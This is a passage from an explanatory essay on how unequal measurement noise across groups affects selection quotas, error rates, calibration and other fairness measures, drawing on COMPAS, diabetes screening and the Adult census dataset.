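Employers and universities often use scores only to draw up a shortlist, then assess the people on it more closely. In a two-stage version of the model, the decision-maker learns the true quality of everyone on the shortlist and picks the best. Emelianov and colleagues prove that parity on the shortlist raises the quality of the final selection if the shortlist is only a little longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half of all candidates. In between, parity can lower quality. In their example with final places for 10% of candidates, parity raised quality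 for shortlists of up to about 20% of candidates and slightly lowered it between 20% and 50%. Across these experiments, parity raised quality by as much as 40% and never lowered it by more than 2%.

Parity can do harm when shortlisted candidates are evaluated again before the final decision. The decision-maker can still reject anyone who turns out to be mediocre, so the shortlist should be judged by each candidate's chance of being exceptional, which greater uncertainty can raise. In the running example, a person with a score of 1.25 has a 2.6% chance of quality above 2 in the noisier group, compared with 1.3% in the better-measured group, even though their estimated quality is lower in the noisier group. A decision-maker looking for exceptional people may therefore want more of the noisier group on the shortlist than parity would allow.

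Parity on the shortlist can also make the final selection less equal. Exceptional people are equally common in both groups, but noise keeps more of them off the shortlist in the noisier group. With the same cut-off of 1.25 for both groups, people of quality 2 reach the shortlist 93% of the time in the better-measured group and 77% of the time in the noisier one. Parity changes these figures to 96% and 72%. In simulations with longer shortlists, Emelianov and colleagues also found that parity increased the final disparity, but they left a full analysis to later work.

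### When the benefit disappears

The single-stage theorem assumes that the groups have the same distribution of quality and that the scores contain no measurement bias. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) relaxes both assumptions.

Bias matters most when it works against the noisier group. Suppose the scores in the running example underrate that group by half a standard deviation of quality (0.5). The theorem then guarantees a gain from parity only if the decision-maker selects fewer than about 5% of candidates or more than half. To select 16%, a decision-maker who ranks by raw score takes 18.0% of the better-measured group and 14.0% of the noisier one. This is close to the best possible selection, because the bias lowers the noisier group in the ranking about as much as a correct adjustment for noise would. Parity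 would therefore lower average quality. If the scores instead underrate the better-measured group, parity raises average quality at every selection rate below one half.

The problem is harder when quality itself may vary more in one group, because noise and real variation look the same in the scores. Raw ranking over-selects the group with the more spread-out scores, whatever the reason for the spread. If noise causes it, the extra places go to lucky people, and a quota improves the selection. But if quality varies more in that group, a quota may exclude very good people, who would have filled many of the extra places. Emelianov and colleagues cite research in which test scores vary by different amounts for boys and girls, and they acknowledge that such data cannot separate the two explanations. A decision-maker who sees only scores therefore needs a later, better measurement of quality to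 tell whether the theorem applies.

Emelianov and colleagues illustrated this balance with the scores of 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Men averaged 30.8 and women 21.2, and more men had very high scores. The researchers treated these scores as true quality and added artificial noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and between 10 and 100 for women. Parity lowered the average quality of a small selection by about 2% when the noise was similar for both sexes, but raised it by up to around 30% (around 20% in the 2021 version of the experiment) when the noise was much greater for women. Because the researchers chose the noise, the experiment can't show whether the exam measures women less accurately. It does suggest that when one group really has more top scorers, a quota improves the selection only if the noise differs greatly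 between groups.

The assumption that quality follows a bell curve seems to matter less. In simulations with three other distributions, including one in which a few people are far better than everyone else, parity did at most 0.1% worse than raw ranking and up to 60% better.

### Quotas for a decision-maker who adjusts for noise

A quota no longer helps if the decision-maker is Bayesian, meaning that it knows how noisy each group's scores are and adjusts for this. Such a decision-maker already makes the best selection that the scores allow, so a quota can only lower the expected quality. When fewer than half of the candidates get places, a parity quota gives the noisier group fewer places than raw ranking would, but more than Bayesian selection would.

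Emelianov and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit. Write ν for the standard deviation of the noisier group's scores divided by that of the other group's. If average quality is not negative and at most half of the candidates get places, then

(quality without quota) / (quality under parity) ≤ 1 + p(ν − 1) / (p + (1 − p)ν)

In the running example with equal groups, the right-hand side is about 1.12, but the actual ratio in the table is 1.007. The ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however extreme the noise, so if the noisier group is a minority, parity can reduce average quality by at most half. This guarantee is weak, but the actual loss is often much smaller. In the earlier example with extreme noise, parity lowers the average quality of the top 10% from 2.47 to 2.25.

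Whether a quota helps therefore depends on which kind of decision-maker it constrains. Emelianov and colleagues think raw ranking fits admissions based on standardized tests, where colleges may not consider group membership. They think the Bayesian model fits better when the noise comes from unfamiliarity with a minority, for example when a board that has rarely worked with female executives assesses a woman. The model implies that if such a board ranked by raw impressions, it would appoint too many women, which is not what boards are usually criticized for. They add that the two kinds of decision-maker should be easy to tell apart, since only the Bayesian one uses group membership. This is true of a written formula but seems less true of people, who can discount an unfamiliar résumé without noticing.

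### When candidates choose how hard to work

The theorems on quotas treat quality as fixed. But unequal noise can also change how hard people try to improve it.

*Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets* (Lundberg and Startz, 1983) models how a noisier signal discourages workers from acquiring skills. As *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) summarizes the model, workers in both groups face the same cost of effort, and a worker's quality equals their effort plus random variation that averages zero. Employers pay each worker their estimated quality. Suppose an effort of e costs e²/2 and, as in the running example, reliability is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other. One more unit of skill raises a worker's score by one unit on average, but it raises their pay by only 0.8 or 0.5, because the employer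 pulls the estimate back toward the group's average. Workers increase their effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra pay, so they choose 0.8 in the better-measured group and 0.5 in the noisier one. Average pay is then also 0.8 and 0.5. If employers must use the same pay scale for everyone, extra effort raises pay equally in both groups, and the gap in effort closes.

The 2022 model replaces wages with a contest for a limited number of places, each worth a reward S. Candidates choose an effort m at a cost of Cm²/2, and C can differ between groups, for example because poorer families find preparatory courses harder to afford. Effort raises a candidate's actual quality, unlike the coaching in Si and Zhou's model. The decision-maker is Bayesian and also sees each candidate's effort, perhaps through courses taken or degrees earned. Emelianov and colleagues prove that the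 contest has exactly one equilibrium, where no candidate could do better by changing their own effort.

When the reward is small, the result is similar to that without effort, and the noisier group is under-represented if places are scarce enough. When the reward is large and effort costs both groups the same, the noisier group works harder on average, and the better-measured group is under-represented. If the noisier group has enough members to fill every place, the better-measured group's share falls toward zero as the reward grows.

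This is the opposite of what Lundberg and Startz found, because here the decision-maker can see effort. It pulls a noisy score toward what it expects from that candidate's own effort rather than toward the group's average, so an extra unit of effort raises the estimate by a full unit in both groups. Effort is then less risky in the noisier group. In the running example, estimates vary around a candidate's effort with a standard deviation of 0.71 in that group and 0.89 in the better-measured one. Members of the better-measured group therefore need a larger safety margin to be confident of getting in, and they give up sooner as the standard rises.

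Differences in the cost of effort matter far more than noise when the reward is large. A candidate who is almost certain to succeed will make an effort of up to about √(2S/C), where the cost equals the reward. Noise changes this limit only slightly, so the group with the lower cost can make more effort than the other however unequal the noise is. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that this is why noisily measured groups are often under-represented in practice, even though the model with equal costs predicts the reverse. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it on data.

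Under demographic parity, candidates compete only within their own group. Members of the previously under-represented group then work harder, because they again have a realistic chance. If both groups have the same cost of effort, the average quality of those selected barely changes when the reward is large. If the costs differ, the result depends on whether the advantaged group, whose cost is lower, could fill all the places by itself. Suppose one group's cost of effort is four times the other's. If the advantaged group makes up half of the candidates and 10% of all candidates get places, parity lowers average quality by 25% in the limit of large rewards. But if the advantaged group makes up 20% of candidates and 30% get places, parity raises average quality by 20%, because members of the small advantaged group now have to outdo each other rather than only people with a higher cost of effort.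 Parity can therefore improve even a Bayesian decision-maker's selection, which is impossible when quality is fixed.

Real candidates may not reach this equilibrium. Emelianov and colleagues simulated candidates who respond each year to the previous year's competition. Both groups raised their effort until one gave up. The other continued until it gave up too, and then the cycle began again. Average effort over the cycle was higher than in equilibrium. When candidates instead responded to the whole history of contests, average effort settled at the equilibrium level.

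The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the decision-maker sees effort. Emelianov and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who cannot see it would rank candidates by raw score, which reverses most of the findings about noise. With equal costs and a large reward, the noisier group would then be under-represented. They do not analyze a contest in which the decision-maker infers effort from the group's average, as Lundberg and Startz's employers do. Many real employers can probably see effort only in part, since a résumé lists degrees and courses but shows little about how hard someone worked for them.

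## Formal analysis: what unequal noise does to fairness measures

A quota equalizes selection rates, but since 2016 most of the dispute over algorithmic fairness has concerned error rates and calibration. That dispute began with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, because defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. Researchers soon proved that both could be true at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists found that rival definitions of a fair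 educational or employment test could not all be satisfied at once.

### Conflicts that come from unequal base rates

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, contains one of the two best-known proofs, which uses three conditions on a risk score. The score must be calibrated within each group. People who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups (balance for the positive class), and the same must hold for people who do not have it (balance for the negative class). The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores that have no threshold. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly.

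Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no classifications. It follows from the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate and v the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. The classifier correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and these fall on the share 1 − p of the group that does not have the outcome. So

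false positive rate = (1 − false negative rate) × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that in both groups 70% of the people a classifier flags have the outcome, and the classifier misses 30% of those who have it. Whatever the algorithm, its false positive rate must then be 30% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 7.5% in a group with a base rate of 20%.

Both proofs depend on unequal base rates, so neither applies to the hiring test in which half of the men and half of the women are qualified. The measures are compatible there in principle, but unequal noise still makes them conflict unless the decision-maker discards information.

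### Equal base rates and unequal noise

Let r be a calibrated score, so that a share r of the people with that score have the outcome. People with high scores are then over-represented among those with the outcome, in proportion to their score. The average score among people with the outcome is therefore the group's average of r², divided by the base rate p. Because the average of r² equals p² + Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of the scores,

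average score with the outcome = p + Var(r)/p

average score without the outcome = p − Var(r)/(1 − p)

The same reasoning applied to the remaining people gives the second formula. Noise affects the formulas through the variance of the scores. When features contain little information about individuals, calibrated scores stay close to the base rate, just as the estimates in the normal model stay close to the group mean.

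Suppose the base rate is 50% in both groups. In the better-measured group, half of the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. In the noisier group, half score 0.7 and half score 0.3, for a variance of 0.04. Qualified people average 0.82 in the better-measured group and 0.58 in the noisier one, while unqualified people average 0.18 and 0.42. Both balance conditions fail, even though every score is calibrated and the base rates are identical. The noise lowers the average score of qualified people in the noisier group by 0.24 and raises that of unqualified people by the same amount.

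The distance k between the two averages is Var(r)/(p(1 − p)), the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains. It is 0.64 in one group and 0.16 in the other. The two averages are p + k(1 − p) and p(1 − k), which gives a short proof of the result of Kleinberg and colleagues. If both averages match across groups, their difference k matches too. Then p(1 − k) can match only if the base rates are equal or k is 1, which means perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, balance holds exactly when k is the same in both groups, meaning that the scores explain the outcome equally well in each.

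Error rates at a threshold behave less predictably than these averages. With the same scores, three thresholds give the following rates.

| Threshold | Better-measured group: false positive rate | Better-measured group: false negative rate | Noisier group: false positive rate | Noisier group: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
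| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The noisier group has more errors of both kinds only at the middle threshold. At the high threshold it has no false positives, because nobody in it gets a job, and at the low threshold it has no false negatives, because everyone in it gets one. An auditor who checked only one error rate at one threshold could easily mistake the noisier group for the better-measured one.

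Checking more measures helps, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair, even when base rates are equal. They write each criterion as a comparison between the groups' averages of some function of the features. The difference between the groups' data can then be treated as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion checks one direction. If the vector is at right angles to every direction on the list, all the criteria hold although the groups still differ. In the normal model, for instance, the groups have equal average estimates and equal selection rates at a threshold set at the mean, so checking only those two measures would reveal no difference, although selection rates differ at every other threshold.

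The theorem is weaker than its slogan because it counts any difference between the groups' features as a violation of some criterion, including many differences that nobody would object to. The paper also shows that satisfying a well-chosen list of criteria shrinks the largest violation that can remain, and that this maximum keeps shrinking as the list grows.

### What it costs to equalize error rates

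A decision-maker who cannot improve the noisier group's measurements can still equalize the error rates by adding noise to the other group's. In the example, reversing a random quarter of the better-measured group's test results lowers the test's accuracy for that group from 90% to 70%, so the group's calibrated scores also become 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and, as in the opening example, the employer gains 1 from a qualified worker and loses 2 on an unqualified one. With the original scores, the employer hires 500 people from each group. In the better-measured group, 450 of those hired are qualified and 50 are not, for a gain of 350. In the noisier group, 350 are qualified and 150 are not, for a gain of 50. After the scrambling, each group yields 50, so the employer's total gain falls from 400 to 100. In the better-measured group, 100 qualified people lose jobs to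 100 unqualified people, while nobody in the noisier group is better off.

That last point changes if jobs are scarce. With only 500 places, the employer would fill all of them with high scorers from the better-measured group, and 450 of those hired would be qualified. After the scrambling, high scorers in both groups look alike. If they share the places equally, the noisier group gets 250, and 175 of those go to qualified people who previously had no chance. Discarding information can therefore help people who compete against a better-measured group, but it is wasteful, because the total number of qualified workers hired falls from 450 to 350.

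The employer loses less if only the false negative rates have to match and places are unlimited. It can keep the original scores and randomly turn away two in nine of the better-measured group's high scorers. It would miss 30% of the qualified people in each group and still gain about 322. The false positive rates would remain far apart, at about 8% and 30%.

### Whether equal error rates lead to better data

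Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equal error rates as a standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They argued, in part, that the standard moves the burden of poor prediction from the people an algorithm misjudges to the organization that runs it. The organization then has a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors.

The example shows how large this incentive is. Suppose a new test measured the noisier group as accurately as the other. Without a rule on error rates, the test would raise the employer's gain from 400 to 700, so the employer would pay up to 300 for it. If the law required both error rates to match across groups, the employer would earn only 100 with the old test and 700 with the new one, and so would pay up to 600, twice as much. But if the new test costs more than 600, the employer will scramble the scores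 instead, and both groups will be measured badly.

Here the groups have equal base rates, and the argument works largely as Hardt and colleagues intended. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that base rates usually differ, and that a gap in error rates is then weak evidence about the quality of the data. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether an algorithm holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whom the decision-maker is only just willing to flag. An error rate, however, averages over everyone, including people far from the margin. A group with more members well above the threshold will have more members flagged in error, even though the threshold is the same for all.

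Corbett-Davies and Goel's evidence comes from the COMPAS data that ProPublica gathered in Broward County, Florida. They fitted a statistical model that predicts arrests for violent offenses from everything in the dataset, including COMPAS's own scores. About 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the white defendants were rearrested for such offenses. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked people about equally well in both groups. At a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. Poorer information about Black defendants, at least as measured by AUC, could not have caused this difference.

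They then deliberately made the information about Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk defendants into larger and larger sets and giving everyone in a set its average risk. Since the overall average of 21% is below the threshold, the merging put more people below it, and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants when the AUC for Black defendants was down to 0.57, barely better than chance. A regulator who looked only at false positive rates would have seen an improvement, even though the people still above the threshold were no longer the riskiest but, as Corbett-Davies and Goel put it, "simply unlucky."

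Degrading the scores is a bad way to equalize the rates. Setting a separate threshold for each group also equalizes them, with fewer drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the required thresholds as 17% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, but these figures seem to be swapped. Lowering the threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap, and the paper goes on to describe white defendants as facing an overly strict standard.

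In the 2023 journal version, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three coauthors made the argument with diabetes screening instead of the Broward figures. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the shares are 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates also differ. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by using a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. But they would then skip some Asian patients who should be tested and test some white patients who do not need it. The paper proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

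Equalizing error rates can also disadvantage the group it is meant to protect. The same paper examines a program that gives extra care to patients with complex needs and has room for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. If the program enrolls the patients most likely to incur high medical costs, 205 of those enrolled are Black, and 758 of all those enrolled turn out to have high costs. Equalizing the false negative rates reduces these numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients are more likely than white patients to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule misses a smaller share of the high-cost Black patients, and equalizing the rates requires a higher threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, equalizing the error rates instead increases the number of Black patients enrolled.

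A group's error rate can even improve because the group is treated worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offenses that mostly involve Black people. Suppose courts had been detaining 200 of the 800 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 25%. If the new policy adds 200 low-risk people whom the courts release, the rate drops to 20%, even though 200 more people have been arrested and the earlier defendants are no better off.

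These examples are strong evidence against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination or poor data. They are weaker grounds for excusing a gap that noise has caused. Risk here means the probability of the outcome given what the algorithm can see, so a group's risk distribution depends partly on the features. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the base rate fixes the average of the distribution and the features determine its spread. When two groups have the same base rate and one has a narrower spread, the features are less informative about that group. Attributing its error rates to the shape of its risk distribution is then another way of attributing them to noise.

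The same difficulty affects attempts to use infra-marginality as a standard of fairness. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure it as the share of people who get a different decision than they would under a single threshold on their true outcome probability. They prove that more accurate classifiers score better on this measure, up to a margin that depends on the dataset. In their experiments on simulated data and on records of income and medical expenses, constraints that equalized group outcomes usually raised the share of such decisions. They warn that a classifier adjusted to be fair by race may disadvantage women of the advantaged race.

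No dataset records a person's true outcome probability, so for the real data Biswas and colleagues used the predictions of a model with all the available features as the benchmark. If those features are noisier for one group, the benchmark is also noisier for that group. The employer in the opening example rejects every qualified woman but would get a perfect score against this benchmark, because it applies one threshold to the best available estimates.

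### Why calibration is not enough

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that its scores were calibrated. Calibration is a reasonable requirement, because without it the same score would mean different risks for different people. But it limits only what a score means on average, so a score can be calibrated while using very little of what is known about a person.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. They imagine a bank that wants to avoid Black borrowers. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with higher default rates. The bank bases its scores on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. Suppose it lends to anyone with an estimated default risk below 10%, and that in one zip code half of the applicants have a risk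 of 4% and half a risk of 26%. The average is 15%, so the bank rejects them all, even the low-risk half. The scores are calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. Corbett-Davies and Goel class this as taste-based discrimination because the bank gives up profit on good borrowers.

Merging people in this way moves their scores toward the group's average, and whether this hurts them depends on where the threshold is. A bank can deny loans to everyone in a group if the group's average score doesn't qualify for one. A court that wanted to favor white defendants could blur their scores until none of them reached the threshold for detention, provided their average risk was below it.

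Unequal noise has the same effect on scores without anyone intending it. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors added error to the ages and body mass indexes of Asian patients in the training data. The estimated risks moved toward the average of 11%, which is far above the screening threshold of 1.5%, so the share of Asian patients above the threshold rose from 81% to 97%. Many of them would have had unnecessary tests, yet the scores remained calibrated. In Broward County, blurring moved people below the threshold instead, because the average there was lower than the threshold.

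A calibration check would therefore give the same result for a bank that ignores its applicants' credit histories, a bank that has none to consult, and a clinic with careless records. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out what information the decision-maker had and what it could have obtained. Comparing the spread of scores between groups can help, since two groups with equal base rates and calibrated scores should have equally spread scores if the algorithm's data are equally informative about both.

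### A dispute about the cost of fairness

Everyone in the Broward debate counts errors against arrest records. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that this exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but the data show only whom the police arrested. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that agrees less well with arrest records may be no worse at predicting crime.

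They trained a common type of model on the COMPAS data and compared its most accurate version with one adjusted to satisfy demographic parity. The adjustment reduced accuracy by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. The paper uses "false positive" inconsistently, but on the reading that fits its argument, the number of Black people wrongly classed as high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly classed as low risk rose from 107 to 250. Among everyone else, the number wrongly classed as high risk fell from 27 to 1, and the number wrongly classed as low risk rose from 124 to 171. The adjusted model seems to have made fewer wrong high-risk classifications mainly because it classed very few people as high risk.

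The amount of bias in the arrest records determines how much of the increase in missed cases is a real harm. For drug offenses, the evidence of bias is strong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offenses. For violent crime, the two sides disagree. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that does not support the view that Black people commit more violent crime once neighborhood conditions are taken into account. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses matches what victims report.

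Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that accuracy at predicting a biased outcome is a poor measure of what society loses. But they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Without such data, they cannot show that the adjusted model predicts crime better or that the extra people it releases are harmless. Their results make it uncertain how much society loses by making the model fairer, but do not show that it loses nothing.

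Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also infer that the dataset is less informative about Black people, because a simple regression was 89% accurate for non-Black people and 81% accurate for Black people. This gap is misleading as evidence of unequal noise because accuracy depends on the base rate. At Broward's rates of violent rearrest, predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be correct for 88% of the white defendants and 79% of the Black defendants, without using any information about them. AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it was nearly the same for both groups. COMPAS is therefore a weak example of unequal noise, although it started the debate. Its disparities come more from different rates of recorded rearrest and, if the records are biased, from faulty outcome labels. Biased labels would also distort the AUC figures, so the data cannot rule out unequal noise.

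### Whether a missed person has been wronged

A qualified woman may be rejected for a job because the test measures women badly, even if the employer uses the evidence correctly and holds her to the same threshold as everyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether statistics like those above can show that she has been treated unfairly.

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that none of the common statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is a requirement of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin whose bias is known. An algorithm reads the bias and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely than tails. This seems perfectly fair to everyone in both rooms. Suppose one room has 12 coins that land heads 75% of the time and 8 that land heads 12.5% of the time, while the other has 10 coins at 60% and 10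 at 40%. Both rooms should see 10 heads in 20 flips. But the algorithm will typically miss 1 of the 10 heads in the first room and 4 of the 10 in the second, and it will wrongly predict heads for 3 people in the first room and 4 in the second. If the algorithm is fair, equal error rates cannot be a requirement of fairness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while fairness concerns how to act. How an algorithm balances false positives against false negatives reflects how much each mistake matters. A balance that differs between groups suggests unfairness but does not prove it. By this test, the group-aware employer in the opening example looks suspect. It makes 10 mistakes of each kind about men, but its 50 mistakes about women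 are all rejections of qualified applicants. If the employer instead ignored sex and hired everyone who passed, it would make 10 mistakes of each kind about men and 20 of each kind about women. The balance would be the same for both sexes, so Hellman's test would not detect that women bear twice as many errors.

Hedden's example has the same structure as unequal noise, with equal base rates and a wider spread of probabilities in one group. But a coin's bias is all there is to know before it is flipped, so no better algorithm could have predicted the result. The woman's case is different because she is already qualified when she applies, and a better test would have shown it. The example therefore supports Hedden's view that unequal error rates alone do not prove unfairness, but it does not show that nobody is to blame for the errors that unequal noise causes.

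Being misjudged is not enough for a complaint either, because an imperfect test misjudges people in every group, as Aigner and Cain pointed out about pay. The woman can add that her risk of being missed was higher from the start because of her sex. Even that may not be a wrong if nobody could have measured women better, or could have done so only at a cost out of proportion to the jobs at stake. Her case is much stronger if the employer could have used a better test, or if someone designed the test around men and never checked whether it worked for women.

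Corbett-Davies and Goel's proposed standard covers only part of this. They call the rejected borrowers in the redlining example creditworthy because the bank would have lent to them if it had used all its information. A bank that never collected the information would pass that test, however cheap the information was. In the journal version, they and their co-authors do say policymakers should weigh the benefits of better data for each group against the cost of gathering it. If an employer skipped that step, the woman's complaint is about the decision not to look more closely, which came before anyone read her result.

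## Experiments on public datasets

The employer in the opening example knew how often the test was wrong about men and about women, but developers who train a model on real data don't know how noisy the features are for each group. They see only people's features and outcomes, so if the model makes more mistakes about one group, they have to work out why. The features may be noisier for that group, the model may be too simple to fit the group or have been trained on too few of its members, or the group's outcomes may be inherently harder to predict.

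### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed a way to separate these causes. They compare a model with two benchmarks. The best possible prediction is what someone would predict from the same features if they also knew the true probability of the outcome. The majority prediction is the answer that most models would give if developers trained the same algorithm on many random samples. A group's error rate then has three parts:

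- noise, the error that even the best possible prediction makes
- bias, the error that arises where the majority prediction differs from the best possible one
- variance, the error that arises because a model trained on one sample can differ from the majority prediction

With N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between two groups is

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the parts of the error need weights to add up to the total, because two mistakes can cancel. For example, where the majority prediction differs from the best possible one, a model that disagrees with the majority agrees with the best prediction, so variance lowers the error.

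"Noise" in this decomposition means Bayes error, the error that even the best possible model makes. Measurement noise, missing features and luck in the outcome can all raise it. "Bias" here means a model's failure to fit the data, which is unrelated to measurement bias. In the opening example, an employer that only wanted to minimize mistakes would misjudge 20% of the men and 40% of the women. No other way of using the test makes fewer mistakes, so both figures are Bayes errors, and the gap between them contains no bias or variance.

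Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different Bayes errors, no model can have equal expected error in both without new information or added bias or variance. Equal error requires differences in bias and variance to offset the difference in Bayes error, but the best possible model has neither. The employer who equalized error rates by randomly reversing some of the better-measured group's test results was adding variance in this sense. Chen and colleagues think adding bias or variance to equalize error makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure anything further.

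A more flexible model reduces the part of the gap due to bias, more training records reduce the part due to variance, and only new features reduce the part due to Bayes error. However, the smaller group does not always have higher variance. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that if both groups share one linear model and their features vary in the same way, sampling error in the model adds equally to their prediction errors, even if one group supplied far fewer records.

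### Estimating Bayes error

Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on random resamples of the data and counting how often its predictions change. Bayes error is harder to estimate, because a dataset records what happened to each person but not how likely it was. Without further assumptions about the data, statisticians can prove little about how close an estimate of it is to the true value.

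One approach predicts that each person will have the most common outcome among their nearest neighbors, the people with the most similar features. If people with nearly identical features often have different outcomes, the features aren't enough to tell them apart. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the single nearest neighbor gives an error rate between one and two times the Bayes error. The observed error rate is therefore an upper bound on the Bayes error, and slightly more than half of it is a lower bound.

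Another approach trains the model on larger and larger samples and fits a curve to the error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, and α and β describe how quickly the error falls. The term δ is the error the model would still make with unlimited records, which is the Bayes error plus any bias.

A newer method estimates the Bayes error using only each person's probability of having the outcome. If that probability is c, the best prediction is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, and the Bayes error is the average of these smaller numbers. In the earlier example with calibrated scores, it is 10% in the group with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 30% in the group with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to estimate the fewest errors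 any classifier could make if selection rates or false negative rates had to be nearly equal across groups. The procedure adjusts each group's threshold until the gap is small enough and then averages the errors. In a test on census income data, none of the fairness algorithms compared beat the estimated limit. But the probabilities came from a fitted model, and a calibrated model that misses a pattern in one group makes that group look less predictable than it is.

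### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their decomposition on three datasets. The most widely used is Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey and records whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with features such as age, education and marital status. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, without sex as a feature. The error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men, give or take 7. The model missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women, and it wrongly classed 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women as high earners.

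The gap in false negative rates shrank by 40% when the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A developer who had imposed a fairness constraint on the smaller sample would have given up accuracy to fix a problem that more records would have partly solved. The fitted curves suggested that with unlimited records the false negative rates would still differ by about 4 percentage points and the false positive rates by about 8.

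Chen and colleagues compared three estimates of Bayes error to see whether it could explain what remained. Two use formulas for the statistical distance between high earners and everyone else. The last row of the table shows the error of a rule that ignores all features and classifies nobody as a high earner.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
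| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |
| Classing nobody as a high earner | 0.30 | 0.10 |

All three methods give higher figures for men, and the nearest-neighbor ranges do not overlap. Chen and colleagues concluded that Bayes error may contribute substantially to the gap. But one method puts men's Bayes error at 4% or less and another at 10% or more, so at least one of them is wrong. The Mahalanobis bounds add almost nothing, since the rule in the last row does about as well or better.

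As in the COMPAS data, base rates confound the comparison, because the guess in the last row is wrong three times as often about men as about women. The nearest-neighbor bounds are 33% to 63% of that guess's error rate for men and 40% to 70% for women. If anything, this suggests that the features are slightly less informative about women.

The model's Brier scores support the same conclusion. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The model scored 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women, while predicting the group's base rate for everyone would score 0.21 and 0.09. The model therefore improves on the base rate by about 38% for men and 33% for women, which are too close to tell apart given the rounding. For calibrated predictions, this proportional improvement equals k, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions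 explain. The higher Bayes error for men on Adult is therefore weak evidence that their features are noisier.

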